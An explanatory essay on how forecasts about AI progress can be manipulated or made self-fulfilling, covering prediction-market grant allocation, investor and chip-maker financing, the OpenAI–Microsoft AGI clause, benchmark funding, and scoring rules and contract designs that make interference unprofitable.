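The lie raises B's chance of winning the grant from 5% to 95%, which is worth $900,000 to the team. To make the lie unprofitable, the foundation would have to pay about $45 million per point instead of $100,000. It would then owe $297 million to an honest trader who corrected B's price from 30 to 60 cents, if the draw favoured B and B succeeded. The repair works for traders who care only about their winnings, but it fails against an applicant when the grant is worth far more than the bets.

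A's team can push its own price back up, as can any neutral trader who recognises the lie. This may protect the better programme, particularly if many informed people are watching. But the contest could also be decided by which team has more money to trade with, much as Solus and GSO bid against each other over Hovnanian's default. The foundation could reduce the advantage of trading last by averaging each price over several days, but a team with $900,000 to gain could afford to keep trading throughout.

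Because the foundation's staff know that applicants can trade, they might dismiss the prices even in a year when the applicants stayed out of the market or traded honestly.

The incentives continue after the foundation announces its choice. If it picks programme B, the market on B stays open until the panel reports. Until then, anyone who holds contracts has a motive to help or hinder the research, just as employees do when they bet on their own company's project. Holders could also try to sway the panel.

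### Who has tried it

At least one AI programme, the AI safety research mentorship programme MARS, has announced a plan of this kind. Its organisers drafted several project proposals, invited people to bet on how well each would turn out if selected, and said they would choose the projects with the best forecasts. In *AI Safety Research Futarchy*, they write that, to their knowledge, nobody had publicly used futarchy to pick concrete research projects before. Because they planned to take the highest forecasts without any random choice, their markets would have the weakness that Othman and Sandholm found. But the organisers wrote the proposals themselves, so no outside team had a grant at stake.

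No AI lab, government or large foundation appears to have tied a decision about AI to a market in this way, though companies and funders have done so in other fields. In 2005 and 2006, GE Energy employees traded contracts on ideas for new technology, and the ideas with the highest average price over the last five days of trading won research funding. Employees could still trade in favour of an idea they liked throughout those five days.

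The most informative recent trial comes from Optimism, which runs a group of linked blockchains. Its *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* explains that in 2025 a play-money market and an ordinary grants council each chose five projects, and each choice came with a grant of 100,000 OP, Optimism's cryptocurrency. The grants were meant to increase the value of the assets that users deposit on these blockchains. After about three months, deposits had grown more in the market's projects than in the council's. But Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* attributes the difference to a single project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked just below its cut-off. One project is too little evidence to show that the market chose better.

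The Uniswap Foundation, another cryptocurrency funder, planned a trial with real grants of $450,000 each for two teams. The foundation's *Conditional Funding Markets* says the winners will use the money to try to increase deposits as much as they can. A team could do this by building something useful, or by paying people to keep money deposited with it until the measurement date. Traders who expected a team to pay for deposits would be right to bid up its price.

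*Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) describes a market-based system for group reasoning that the two worked on in late 2025. They write that using markets to make real decisions "generally appears to be a hard problem", and their system did not yet have a principled way to do it.

Optimism also distinguishes between which projects grew and whether its grants caused the growth. A market that forecasts growth "if funded" may favour a project that would have grown anyway, even if every trader is honest. The foundation choosing between AI programmes would have the same problem. A team with plenty of other money might be the most likely to satisfy the panel but also need the grant least. To find the programme that would benefit most, the foundation would also need a forecast of how each would do without its money, and it could check that forecast only for the programme it turned down.

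## Can labs, investors and funders make their own AI forecasts come true?

Labs, investors and funders can help make their forecasts come true because they pay for the work being forecast. They also have far more at stake than anyone trading event contracts. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* that the chip designer spent that sum on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 25, 2026. That is roughly twice the trading volume on CFTC-registered prediction markets in all of 2025.

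Unlike event contracts, shares are never settled by a ruling on whether a forecast came true. A shareholder can sell as soon as enough people believe a forecast, so she can profit either by making it come true or by keeping it believable until she has sold.

She also has to split the gains from any interference with the other owners. If she owns a fraction s of a company, and an action that costs her c would raise the company's value by ΔV, the action pays only if

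sΔV > c

Suppose a fund owns 1% of a lab worth $500 billion and could raise the lab's value by 2%, or $10 billion, by spending $1 billion to speed up a data centre. The fund's stake would rise by $100 million, leaving it with a net loss of $900 million, while the other owners would gain $9.9 billion without spending anything. Small investors therefore have little reason to pay to make a forecast come true. A founder with a large holding has more reason to, and so does a supplier that sells to the whole industry.

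### From forecast to profit

People who worry about self-fulfilling AI forecasts usually have a loop in mind. A forecast of fast progress raises capital, which pays for computing power and staff. These produce progress, early investors get rich, and the next forecast becomes easier to believe.

| Link | Evidence | What people assume |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast attracts capital | Good for one fund, weak for the industry | That the money would not have come anyway |
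| Capital buys computing power and staff | Strong | Very little |
| Computing power and staff produce progress | Fairly good | How much an extra dollar adds |
| Earlier investors gain | Mixed | That prices hold up until they sell |

The second link is the easiest to check. US Federal Reserve figures summarised in Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026) show that borrowing for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Much of this money reaches Nvidia, whose data-centre sales more than doubled in a year to $107.6 billion a quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

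The most direct evidence for the third link comes from inside a lab. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that by October 2026 the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. That help requires computing power, and in September Anthropic used about 15% of its own for Claude's work inside the company. A lab can therefore buy more research effort without hiring anybody. But METR's estimate doesn't show how much another billion dollars would speed up progress.

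The last link is less reliable than the loop's critics tend to assume. Nvidia's quarterly sales doubled in a year, yet its market value fell from a peak of more than $5 trillion to $3.7 trillion by November 18, 2026, a few days after its chief executive resigned. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the trading firm Jane Street had taken a loss through its stake in an AI hedge fund, but in November that it stood to gain $35 billion on Anthropic shares it had bought out of a bankruptcy.

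A forecast that affects progress through several steps can have a weak effect even if every step is real. Suppose most people expect 100 units of progress next year, and a famous forecaster predicts 110. Her forecast brings in 5% more capital, which buys 4% more computing power, which produces 1% more progress. The result is 101 units, only one of the 10 extra units she predicted. To fulfil itself completely, her forecast would have to cause 10% more progress. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

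### Nvidia and its customers

Nvidia has invested mainly in AI labs, companies that finance data centres, and other private firms. It owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which run their models partly on its chips. Critics call this circular financing because some of the money comes back to Nvidia as orders.

Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of shares in a lab, and the lab spends all of the money on Nvidia chips. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so the chips cost it about $2.5 billion to supply. It reports $10 billion in sales and has in effect paid about $2.5 billion for the shares, so it makes a profit even if the shares are worth only $3 billion.

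That reasoning holds only if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. If another customer would have paid $10 billion in cash for them, Nvidia has paid full price for the shares and created no extra demand. The second case is probably closer to the truth at the moment. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts in November that its suppliers were "working feverishly to build more". If demand weakens, the first case becomes more likely and the temptation to prop up sales grows.

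The share purchases alone can't explain Nvidia's growth. Nvidia reported sales of $212 billion in the last two quarters. Even if all $58.1 billion of the share purchases had come back as orders, they would have made up less than 28% of that amount. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in quarterly data-centre sales, and they pay for much of their equipment out of their own profits. This is only partly reassuring, because some of the computing power they buy is for labs that Nvidia has funded.

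Nvidia can create more demand per dollar with guarantees, since it pays nothing unless something goes wrong. Kress put Nvidia's credit guarantees at $118 billion, of which $105 billion supports a single data-centre project in Ohio that will house Nvidia equipment. Chip makers also promise lenders that the chips a borrower puts up as security will keep a minimum value, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an account of the Fed's findings. A small cloud company can then borrow to buy chips that no lender would have financed on the company's credit alone.

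This is mostly productive fulfilment, because the data centres exist and people use them. It is partly empty because the sales can mislead investors about demand. An investor who sees Nvidia's revenue double may take it as proof that customers value AI that much, when some of the money came from Nvidia or from lenders relying on its promises.

If demand falls short, Nvidia's shareholders lose on both chip sales and the value of its investments. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, calls the company "double exposed". Nvidia has also raised its purchase commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, so it stands to lose even more if its own forecast is wrong. The losses would spread well beyond Nvidia. Lichtenberg reports that bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier part of the debt, and that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of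 exposure to the technology companies, developers and lenders involved.

There is a precedent from the late 1990s, when equipment makers such as Lucent lent telecoms companies money to buy their equipment and lost heavily when many of those customers failed. The Fed notes that investment in data centres may soon be growing faster than telecoms investment did then, but also that the biggest cloud companies' strong cash flow had, at least until this year, reduced their need to borrow.

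### A forecaster who invests in his forecast

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that AI would reach human level by 2027 and superintelligence by 2030 (Cassidy, 2026, *What Does the Humbling of Leopold Aschenbrenner Mean for the A.I. Bubble?*). At about the same time he launched a hedge fund of the same name, which bought shares in chip, power and data-centre companies and bet against industries that AI might hurt. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, writes that the essay and the fund "reinforced each other". The essay gave his case for investing, and the fund showed that he believed it. According to a spokesperson, he had put almost all of his own wealth into the fund.

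Many of Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts have come true. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker profile that lists several, including that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget and that software companies would struggle as AI automated their work.

It is much harder to show that he helped make them come true. A specialist in AI governance told Goldman that the essay repackaged ideas that were already common wisdom inside the leading labs, so the labs would presumably have built the same models without it. The fund mostly traded listed shares, and when an investor buys those on an exchange, the money goes to the seller, not the company. A higher share price helps the company raise money later, but the fund's peak size of $45 billion is small next to the amounts the industry has borrowed.

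Aschenbrenner did have some influence over other investors. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, and investors sold AI shares in a panic. Graham Duncan, an adviser to Aschenbrenner's fund, told Goldman that a major technology fund reportedly kept its shares after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine." Son (2026) writes in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* that Aschenbrenner's followers also combed the fund's quarterly filings for ideas.

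Aschenbrenner's fame hurt him in July 2026. Chip shares fell, the banks that had lent to his fund demanded cash, and he had to sell most of its listed shares to a rival, Citadel, at a discount. Sen and Saini (2026) report that the fund lost 67% that month. Son cites reports that borrowing had raised its leverage to as much as 400%. If that means the fund's holdings were worth four times its investors' money, a 17% fall in those holdings was enough to cause the loss. Aschenbrenner told investors that other traders had also attacked shares publicly associated with the fund, and he compared the experience to a bank run.

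Investors who backed the same forecaster gained or lost depending on when they joined the fund. By Varun's figures, $100 invested at the start of 2026 grew to $539 before the crash. Although AI kept improving, the fund then lost 65% over the third quarter, which left about $189. Someone who invested $100 at the beginning of July, when the forecasts looked most convincing, had $35 left at the end of September.

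Aschenbrenner has since made bolder predictions. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) describes a November letter in which he backs Anthropic, his fund's largest private holding, and expects Nvidia to lose its advantage over competitors. In the letter, he also predicts that the leading labs' combined annual revenue will pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He benefits if people believe this, but customers will decide whether it comes true, and his fund is far too small to make up a shortfall. The forecast has a number and a date, so his investors will be able to check it.

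### The clause that depended on AGI

Under its agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI could in principle have changed who got paid by announcing a technical achievement. From 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights covered only technology that OpenAI developed before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That definition is too vague to settle a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report that the two companies agreed in 2023 on a more concrete test, under which AGI would be reached when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

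On a literal reading, OpenAI could have met the test with systems capable of generating the profits, even if it had not yet earned them. A confident revenue forecast might then have counted as evidence that AGI had arrived.

The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Quite a lot still depended on the panel:

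- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service would last until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to the models and products themselves would continue until 2032 either way, which removed part of the incentive to declare AGI early.

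If OpenAI had owed Microsoft $10 billion a year, ending the payments a year early would have saved it $10 billion. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would have recovered up to $2.7 billion through the value of its shares, but it would still have been at least $7.3 billion worse off. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. An early declaration would have resembled Hovnanian's missed interest payment because it would have moved money without changing the technology.

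The panel made this harder, in a role similar to that of ISDA's committee, which now judges whether a default is genuine. But the announcement did not say who would sit on the panel or how they would recognise AGI. Experts could reasonably have disagreed, and each company would have wanted experts likely to side with it.

Microsoft and OpenAI then removed most of the problem. In April 2026, Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 and is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

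About four months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it marked the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Under the old terms, lawyers for both companies would have had to consider whether this counted as a declaration of AGI, but OpenAI now owes Microsoft the same share of its revenue whatever it calls the model. The phrase may still help OpenAI attract customers and investors.

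### Paying for the test

A lab can also pay for the measure people use to judge its progress. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. At the time, the best models could solve fewer than 2%. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%.

Epoch disclosed only around the time of that announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing this earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted Epoch should have been more open. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch also began setting aside 50 problems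 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%. The difference from OpenAI's own result isn't evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had given the model more computing time, the set of problems had changed, and the public model was a different version. But anyone who had bet on o3's score would have won or lost depending on which test settled the bet.

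OpenAI had a stake in the result because a good score would help its reputation and, through that, its ability to raise money. It could have trained on the answers to raise the score without improving the model, although a much better score on the 50 reserved problems would be hard to fake. Doing so would have hurt rival labs and anyone who relied on the score. But difficult problems are expensive to write, and the test might not have existed without OpenAI's money. Arena is in a similar position because labs pay it for evaluations. Disclosure at the start would have done Epoch little harm and let readers make up their own minds.

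Labs have since begun to write down rules for outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a programme that brought in four outside organisations in November 2026 and includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

Philanthropists can have a conflict of interest too. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was an early investor in Anthropic. His foundation has funded research into when powerful AI will arrive and supported Epoch. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, is also a major funder of AI safety research. Both could become much richer if the forecasts of fast progress that circulate among their grantees prove right.

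Their grants do not obviously serve that interest. Much of the research they fund warns about the dangers of AI, and governments that took the warnings seriously might slow down the companies in which the donors hold shares. Forecasters who depend on a few like-minded donors may also be reluctant to disagree with them, even if the donors own no shares.

The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest. It is a charity that controls OpenAI and owns a large part of it, so its wealth rises with the company's value. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the company, points out that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. A grant from the foundation could promote both AI's benefits and OpenAI's sales, so the directors would not have to choose between them.

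### Isn't this what shares are for?

Companies give staff shares to encourage them to make the company succeed. An engineer who owns part of a lab and stays late to fix a model is helping to make a forecast of the lab's success come true, and nobody should want to stop her. A rule against profiting from outcomes you can influence would ban most private business.

Competition also keeps any one company's performative power low. A lab that announces a breakthrough and fails to deliver it will lose customers to a lab that has one. Nvidia comes closest to being an exception, because it sells to nearly everyone in the industry.

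Elon Musk's forecasts about driverless cars show how little a strong motive can achieve when the technology isn't ready. In October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year. He owned about a fifth of Tesla and, as its chief executive, could direct its engineers, but neither forecast came true. Tesla began a paid robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a small number of cars and an employee in each.

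A forecast can make shareholders a lot of money without ever coming true. Tesla's market value rose more than tenfold between the end of 2016 and the end of 2020. The company also sold many more ordinary cars in that time, so Musk's self-driving forecasts don't explain the whole rise, but investors plainly did not punish him for missing his dates. Customers who had paid thousands of dollars for a "Full Self-Driving" option were still waiting for what he had promised.

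### Do published timelines speed up the race?

Some people who work on AI safety object to forecasts of fast progress even when they think the forecasts are right. They worry that each lab or government that reads "AGI by 2027" will conclude that its rivals are about to get there first, and will spend more and test less. Its rivals would see this and do the same, and AGI would arrive sooner and with fewer precautions.

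Aschenbrenner attracted this criticism because he argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Goldman quotes a critic who says many people agree with his arguments but disapprove of "stoking the U.S.-China race". Some safety researchers felt he had turned their warnings into a sales pitch for investors.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, drew the same objection. It describes, month by month, how competition between American and Chinese projects might lead to superintelligence within a few years. The researcher Saffron Huang argued that the scenario made frightening outcomes more likely by making them seem unavoidable.

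Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote in the scenario that it was a prediction, not a recommendation. They included a second ending in which the leading American project slows down, invited readers to argue with them, and offered prizes for alternative scenarios. They hoped a concrete story would help people avoid the bad outcome. Their financial motives also look different from Aschenbrenner's. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he was prepared to give up shares that made up most of his family's wealth to remain free to criticise the company.

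Accuracy is a weaker defence of a forecast than it sounds. If an AI race resembles the bank-run example, a forecast of a race could be accurate partly because people read it.

However, the race was well under way before either publication. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the labs had been competing openly since ChatGPT's release the following month. Lab executives already had their own forecasts. The readers most likely to change their minds were in government and finance, where fewer people had been paying attention. Goldman reports that national security officials passed Aschenbrenner's essay around, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected some of them to decide that it "requires action".

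That action could make the forecast more or less likely to come true. An official who believes that superintelligence is two years off might demand a crash programme or a treaty. The Ebola forecast probably helped to prevent the epidemic it described, and people who publish alarming AI timelines hope for a similar effect. If they stayed silent, the labs would keep planning around their private forecasts, while everybody else would have less time to prepare.

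A forecaster who is worried about encouraging a race can publish one forecast for what happens if governments compete and another for what happens if they agree to slow down. *AI 2027* goes partway by describing two endings, but it gives no probability for either, so readers have to guess how much a slowdown would reduce the danger.

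## How can a question be written and scored so that interference does not pay?

Interference is unprofitable when the most anyone can gain by changing a result is less than the cost of changing it. A trader who already holds N contracts gains by interfering if Nd > c, where d is how far she can move the probability and c is what that costs her. An exchange can limit N, or settle its contracts in a way that lowers d or raises c. A sponsor who pays forecasters directly, such as a lab that asks its engineers when a model will be ready, can also pay them more when the outcome is good.

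### Forecasters who want what the sponsor wants

A company that pays its staff to forecast whether a product will launch on time may give some of them a reason to delay it. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, looked for payment rules that avoid this. They call a rule principal-aligned if it never rewards a forecaster for harming the principal, the party paying for the forecasts.

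The quadratic rule fails this test. If an engineer has reported a 20% chance of an on-time launch, she receives 96 cents if the launch is late and 36 cents if it is on time. If she can still revise her report, she can gain by making a delay more certain. The lab can remove both motives by paying her an extra dollar for an on-time launch:

S = 1 − (x − p)² + x

Here x is 1 if the launch is on time and 0 if it is late, and p is her report. The extra dollar doesn't depend on p, so she still does best by reporting her true belief. An on-time launch now earns her 2p dollars more than a late one, so she never gains by delaying it. Pushing the chance down from 50% to 10% would cut her expected payment from $1.25 to $1.01. A smaller bonus wouldn't always be enough, because without the bonus, an engineer who reported 0% would lose a full dollar if the launch was on time.

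The new rule has the same effect as giving her a dollar and letting her buy contracts that each pay $1 if the launch is on time. The price starts at zero and rises by 5 cents for every tenth of a contract she buys. If she believes the chance is 60%, she stops at a price of 60 cents, having bought 1.2 contracts for 36 cents in total. The lab can work out her belief from how many she bought.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, reach a similar result for an expert whose recommendation the sponsor always follows. The only payment rules that make him honest give or sell him shares in the sponsor's project. The sponsor cannot let anyone advising on the project bet against it. These rules can reward the expert for accurately estimating the project's average value but not its risks, so the sponsor also learns less than she might like.

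Bonuses become expensive when there are many forecasters. In a market that uses the quadratic rule, each trader earns only the improvement she makes to the price. If the price starts at 50 cents, the sponsor pays out at most 25 cents in total, however many people trade. But a trader who lowers the price from 50 to 20 cents is 60 cents better off if the launch is late than if it is on time, so the sponsor would have to offer her a 60-cent bonus for an on-time launch. Since any trader might be able to delay the launch, the sponsor has to offer each one a bonus. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the cost of a principal-aligned scheme relative to an ordinary one grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

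A sponsor could always save money by shrinking every payment, so a fair comparison needs a minimum reward for being informed. In a 2009 erratum, Shi and colleagues measure this reward as the amount a forecaster could lose by always giving the same answer instead of the truth. Under the quadratic rule, someone who always reports 50% loses 25 cents when the true chance is 0% or 100%. The bonus doesn't change that figure, so it costs the sponsor more without giving anyone a stronger reason to study the question.

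The lab also has to be sure what it wants, because a bonus for an on-time launch would have rewarded the release manager who talked her engineers out of another week of testing. Shi and colleagues extend their model to cases where the sponsor's preferences are uncertain and find a similar extra cost.

### Rewarding an early finish

Forecasts of how long a task will take have a related problem. An engineer who predicts 12 days and finishes in 10 can improve her accuracy by pretending to work for two more days. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, describe a family of scores that reward accuracy without rewarding delay. For a task that can take at most 20 days, one of them is

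S = (20 − t)² − (r − t)²

where r is the number of days she predicted and t is the number she took. She scores 96 points if she hands the work in on day 10 and only 64 if she waits until day 12. Her prediction affects only the second term, so she still does best by reporting the time she expects to take.

Her manager may make the forecast using what she tells him. If the company scored him on accuracy and gave her more points for beating a long forecast, the two could agree on a late date and finish on that date. Bacon and colleagues show that they would no longer gain from this if both received a score like the one above, because their combined score also falls with every day of delay.

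The model assumes that the engineer can't pass off unfinished work as finished and that she cares only about her score. An engineer with a large outside bet on a late launch might still slow down.

### Tools for settling a bet

A public exchange can't do much with these payment rules because it has no sponsor to pay the bonuses, and for every trader who gains when a launch succeeds, another gains when it fails. It has to rely on how it writes and settles its contracts. Castle recommends that exchanges avoid measures that are cheap to manipulate, and that they ask the source about high-value markets before listing them.

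Averaging a measure over time reduces the effect of brief manipulation, as Polymarket's switch to 60-second average Bitcoin prices showed, but it helps less when the effect lasts. Arena calculates its scores from accumulated votes, so any fake votes it fails to detect will affect the leaderboard every day from then on. If those votes were cast before the averaging period began, averaging would not reduce their effect.

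Delaying settlement gives the source time to find fraud, but this helps only if the contract accepts corrected figures. Under the terms of Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* contract on Arena's leading model, revisions made after expiration don't count. Kalshi also normally settles by the day after expiration unless it is reviewing the outcome. Waiting two weeks would cost a trader with $10,000 at stake only about $19 in interest at 5% a year. The greater difficulty is that new votes and models would keep arriving during the delay, so the contract would have to specify that only votes cast before the deadline count, and the source would have to publish a table calculated from those votes.

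Using several independent sources makes manipulation harder. With three leaderboards and a majority rule, a manipulator would have to change the winner on two of them. But sources may be less independent than they look. Chainlink combined Bitcoin prices from many exchanges, but pushing the price on Binance moved them all. Similarly, a lab could improve its position on several leaderboards at once by entering a specially tuned model. Even without manipulation, the three leaderboards could each have a different winner, leaving no majority.

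Some questions need human judges, who may themselves have bet on the answer. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) proposes a contract that pays $1 multiplied by the fraction of judges who vote Yes. If 14 out of 20 vote Yes, each Yes contract pays 70 cents. A judge with 10,000 contracts can then gain only $500 by lying, compared with $10,000 if he had the deciding vote under majority rule. The exchange can also assign judges after trading has closed, so that nobody can buy contracts knowing that he will judge the outcome.

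Each judge also receives a payment, funded by trading fees, if their vote matches that of another judge chosen at random. If the question is clear enough that two honest judges agree 95% of the time, a liar's chance of matching falls to 5%. A payment of about $556 for a match would make lying cost a judge $500 on average. On a vaguer question, where honest judges agree 65% of the time, the payment would have to be about $1,667. For 20 judges that comes to as much as $33,000, or a 2% fee on nearly $1.7 million of trading. The scheme is therefore affordable when the question is clear and no judge holds many contracts. It protects only the ruling, so a lab employee could still delay the launch.

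Rules for ties matter because an all-or-nothing contract can make a tiny difference in the measure worth a whole dollar. An exchange could split the dollar when two companies are very close. This halves the reward for changing the measure slightly, but it creates new boundaries where the split begins and ends. A payout that rises steadily with a company's lead avoids these boundaries. If it rose from nothing when the company trailed by 10 points to $1 when it led by 10, each point would be worth only 5 cents, but traders could no longer read the price as the probability of winning.

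A position limit should keep N below c/d. Suppose 20,000 comparisons on Arena, at 20 cents each, would raise a company's chance of finishing first by 35 percentage points. The attack would cost $4,000, so it wouldn't pay for anyone holding fewer than about 11,400 contracts. But ten friends could split the cost and each buy up to the limit, so the exchange may also need to cap the whole market. The exchange also has to know what an attack would cost, which depends on the attacker. If an employee could change the probability of a launch by 50 percentage points at a personal cost of $500, the limit would have to be below 1,000 contracts. Applying that limit to everyone would leave little reward for honest research.

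### Can an exchange cancel a rigged bet?

A contract could also include a clause that cancels all bets if somebody changed the result in order to win. Like ISDA's test for arranged defaults, the clause would be hard to apply predictably. The exchange would have to establish why somebody acted, and a lab that postpones a launch can nearly always cite a bug as the reason.

Exchanges already struggle to settle questions simpler than motive. In November 2025 Polymarket quietly opened its US platform to a small group of testers. Traders who had bet more than $59 million on whether the platform would launch that year disagreed about whether this counted as going "live", and the question went to a blockchain vote, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). With a clause about motive, voters would have to decide something much harder, and some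 of them might have money on the answer.

Under its terms for a contract on model releases, Kalshi can start a review of the outcome "at its sole discretion" before the contract settles. It can therefore respond to a trick nobody foresaw. But traders can't tell in advance which tricks Kalshi will act on, and the losing side of any close bet has a reason to demand a review.

Refunds also create an incentive to interfere. Suppose a trader paid $7,000 for 10,000 No contracts on whether a company will finish first, and the company now seems certain to do so. He stands to lose the full $7,000. If he buys fake votes for that company and makes sure the exchange notices, the exchange cancels the bet under the clause and refunds his money.

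An exchange can avoid most of this by making the clause depend on something the source does. It could promise to use the corrected table if Arena removes fake votes within two weeks, regardless of who bought them or why. Traders would know the test in advance, and a losing trader who added fake votes for the leader would gain nothing when Arena removed them. This wouldn't help with launch dates, because no correction can undo a delay that somebody caused to win a bet.

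### Rewriting a real contract

Polymarket's contract on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026 shows how a question might combine these tools. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* and Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* both reproduce its rules. Polymarket will check Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern time on December 31 and choose the winner in the same way as in the one-day June contract. If Arena's website is down, Polymarket will use the first table available after it comes back. If the website never comes back, Polymarket will use another source, which the rules don't name.

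These choices can change between versions of a contract. The previous year's version, which Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* reproduces, used Arena's scores with style control on, so two contracts with almost the same title could have had different winners.

| Original rule | Change | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The title asks about the "best AI model" | Ask which company led Arena's text table in December | Disputes over what "best" means | A duller title |
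| One check at noon on December 31 | Average each company's top daily score over December | A launch or burst of votes on the last day deciding the bet | Models released late in the month hardly count |
| Style control off | Style control on | Labs gaining from longer or neater answers | Arena could change how it makes the correction |
| Any ranked model counts | A model counts once it has 10,000 votes | A lucky first score winning | A new model has to wait |
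| The table at the time of the check is final | Use scores that Arena has corrected by January 14, based only on votes cast in time | Fake votes that Arena finds within two weeks | A delay, and Arena's cooperation |
| Alphabetical order as the last tie-break | Companies within 2 points of first place share the dollar | A fraction of a point being worth a whole dollar | Some bets end in a split, so the price is harder to read |
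| An unnamed backup source | Use copies of the table that Polymarket saves each day | Disputes over the backup, or gains from taking the website down | The saved tables may include fake votes |
| No position limit in the rules | At most 10,000 contracts per person | Profit from an attack that costs $4,000 and adds 35 points | Informed traders earn less, and one person may use several wallets |

The new rule could read as follows:

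> This market resolves to the company whose top text model has the highest average Arena score for December 1–31, 2026, with style control on. Polymarket will use each day's score at noon Eastern time and count a model only from the day it reaches 10,000 votes. It will use Arena's corrected scores as of January 14, 2027, excluding votes cast after each daily check. If Arena has not published corrected scores by then, Polymarket will use the tables it saved each day. Polymarket will split the payout equally among contracts on all companies within 2 points of the highest average. No person may hold more than 10,000 contracts.

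The average makes the biggest difference. Suppose one company scores 1540 every day, while a rival scores 1530 until it releases a stronger model that scores 1560 on December 31. The rival wins under the original rule. Under the new one, it loses with an average of about 1531, even if the model has enough votes to count on its first day. A trader who wants to know who leads at the end of the year might reasonably prefer the original rule.

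The 10,000-vote requirement is also a compromise. Even with that many votes, luck can put a score about 7 points too high or too low, which is more than the margin for a tie. A higher requirement would exclude more new models, including some that are better than everything else in the table.

The rewritten contract has no cancellation clause because the correction rule covers the fake votes Arena finds, and nobody has to prove a motive. Fake votes that Arena misses would still count, and so would votes for a model that a lab had tuned to please Arena's voters.

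The longer rule would probably also deter some traders, and the original market was already small. On July 29, its xAI contract had a total volume of $29,700 and $35,100 in open orders, according to Orrery. An exchange could keep the simple version, with a low position limit, for quick bets and offer the longer one for larger trades.

### Platforms that don't use money

Users of forecasting sites such as Metaculus, which don't sell contracts, compete for points, reputation and sometimes prizes. According to LessWrong's *Scoring Rules*, all Metaculus scores are types of logarithmic score, so a user who can change an event has the same reason to make it more predictable as a forecaster paid by score. The motive is weak when only points are at stake, but a contest can make it much stronger.

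*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) explains that contests with a few large prizes reward people for finishing first. Imagine 20 forecasters who all believe an event has a 60% chance, with $1,000 for the best score. If they all report 60%, each expects to win $50. If one reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so she expects $600. Raising the chance of the event from 60% to 80% would earn her another $200 on average. Paying everyone according to their score would remove the reason to exaggerate, but each person's share would be small and the contest would be less exciting.

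This can happen without forecasters planning it. The paper points out that people who happen to exaggerate may rise to the top, and that others may learn the wrong lesson by treating a flawed score as feedback. Common scoring rules also discourage people from sharing what they know.

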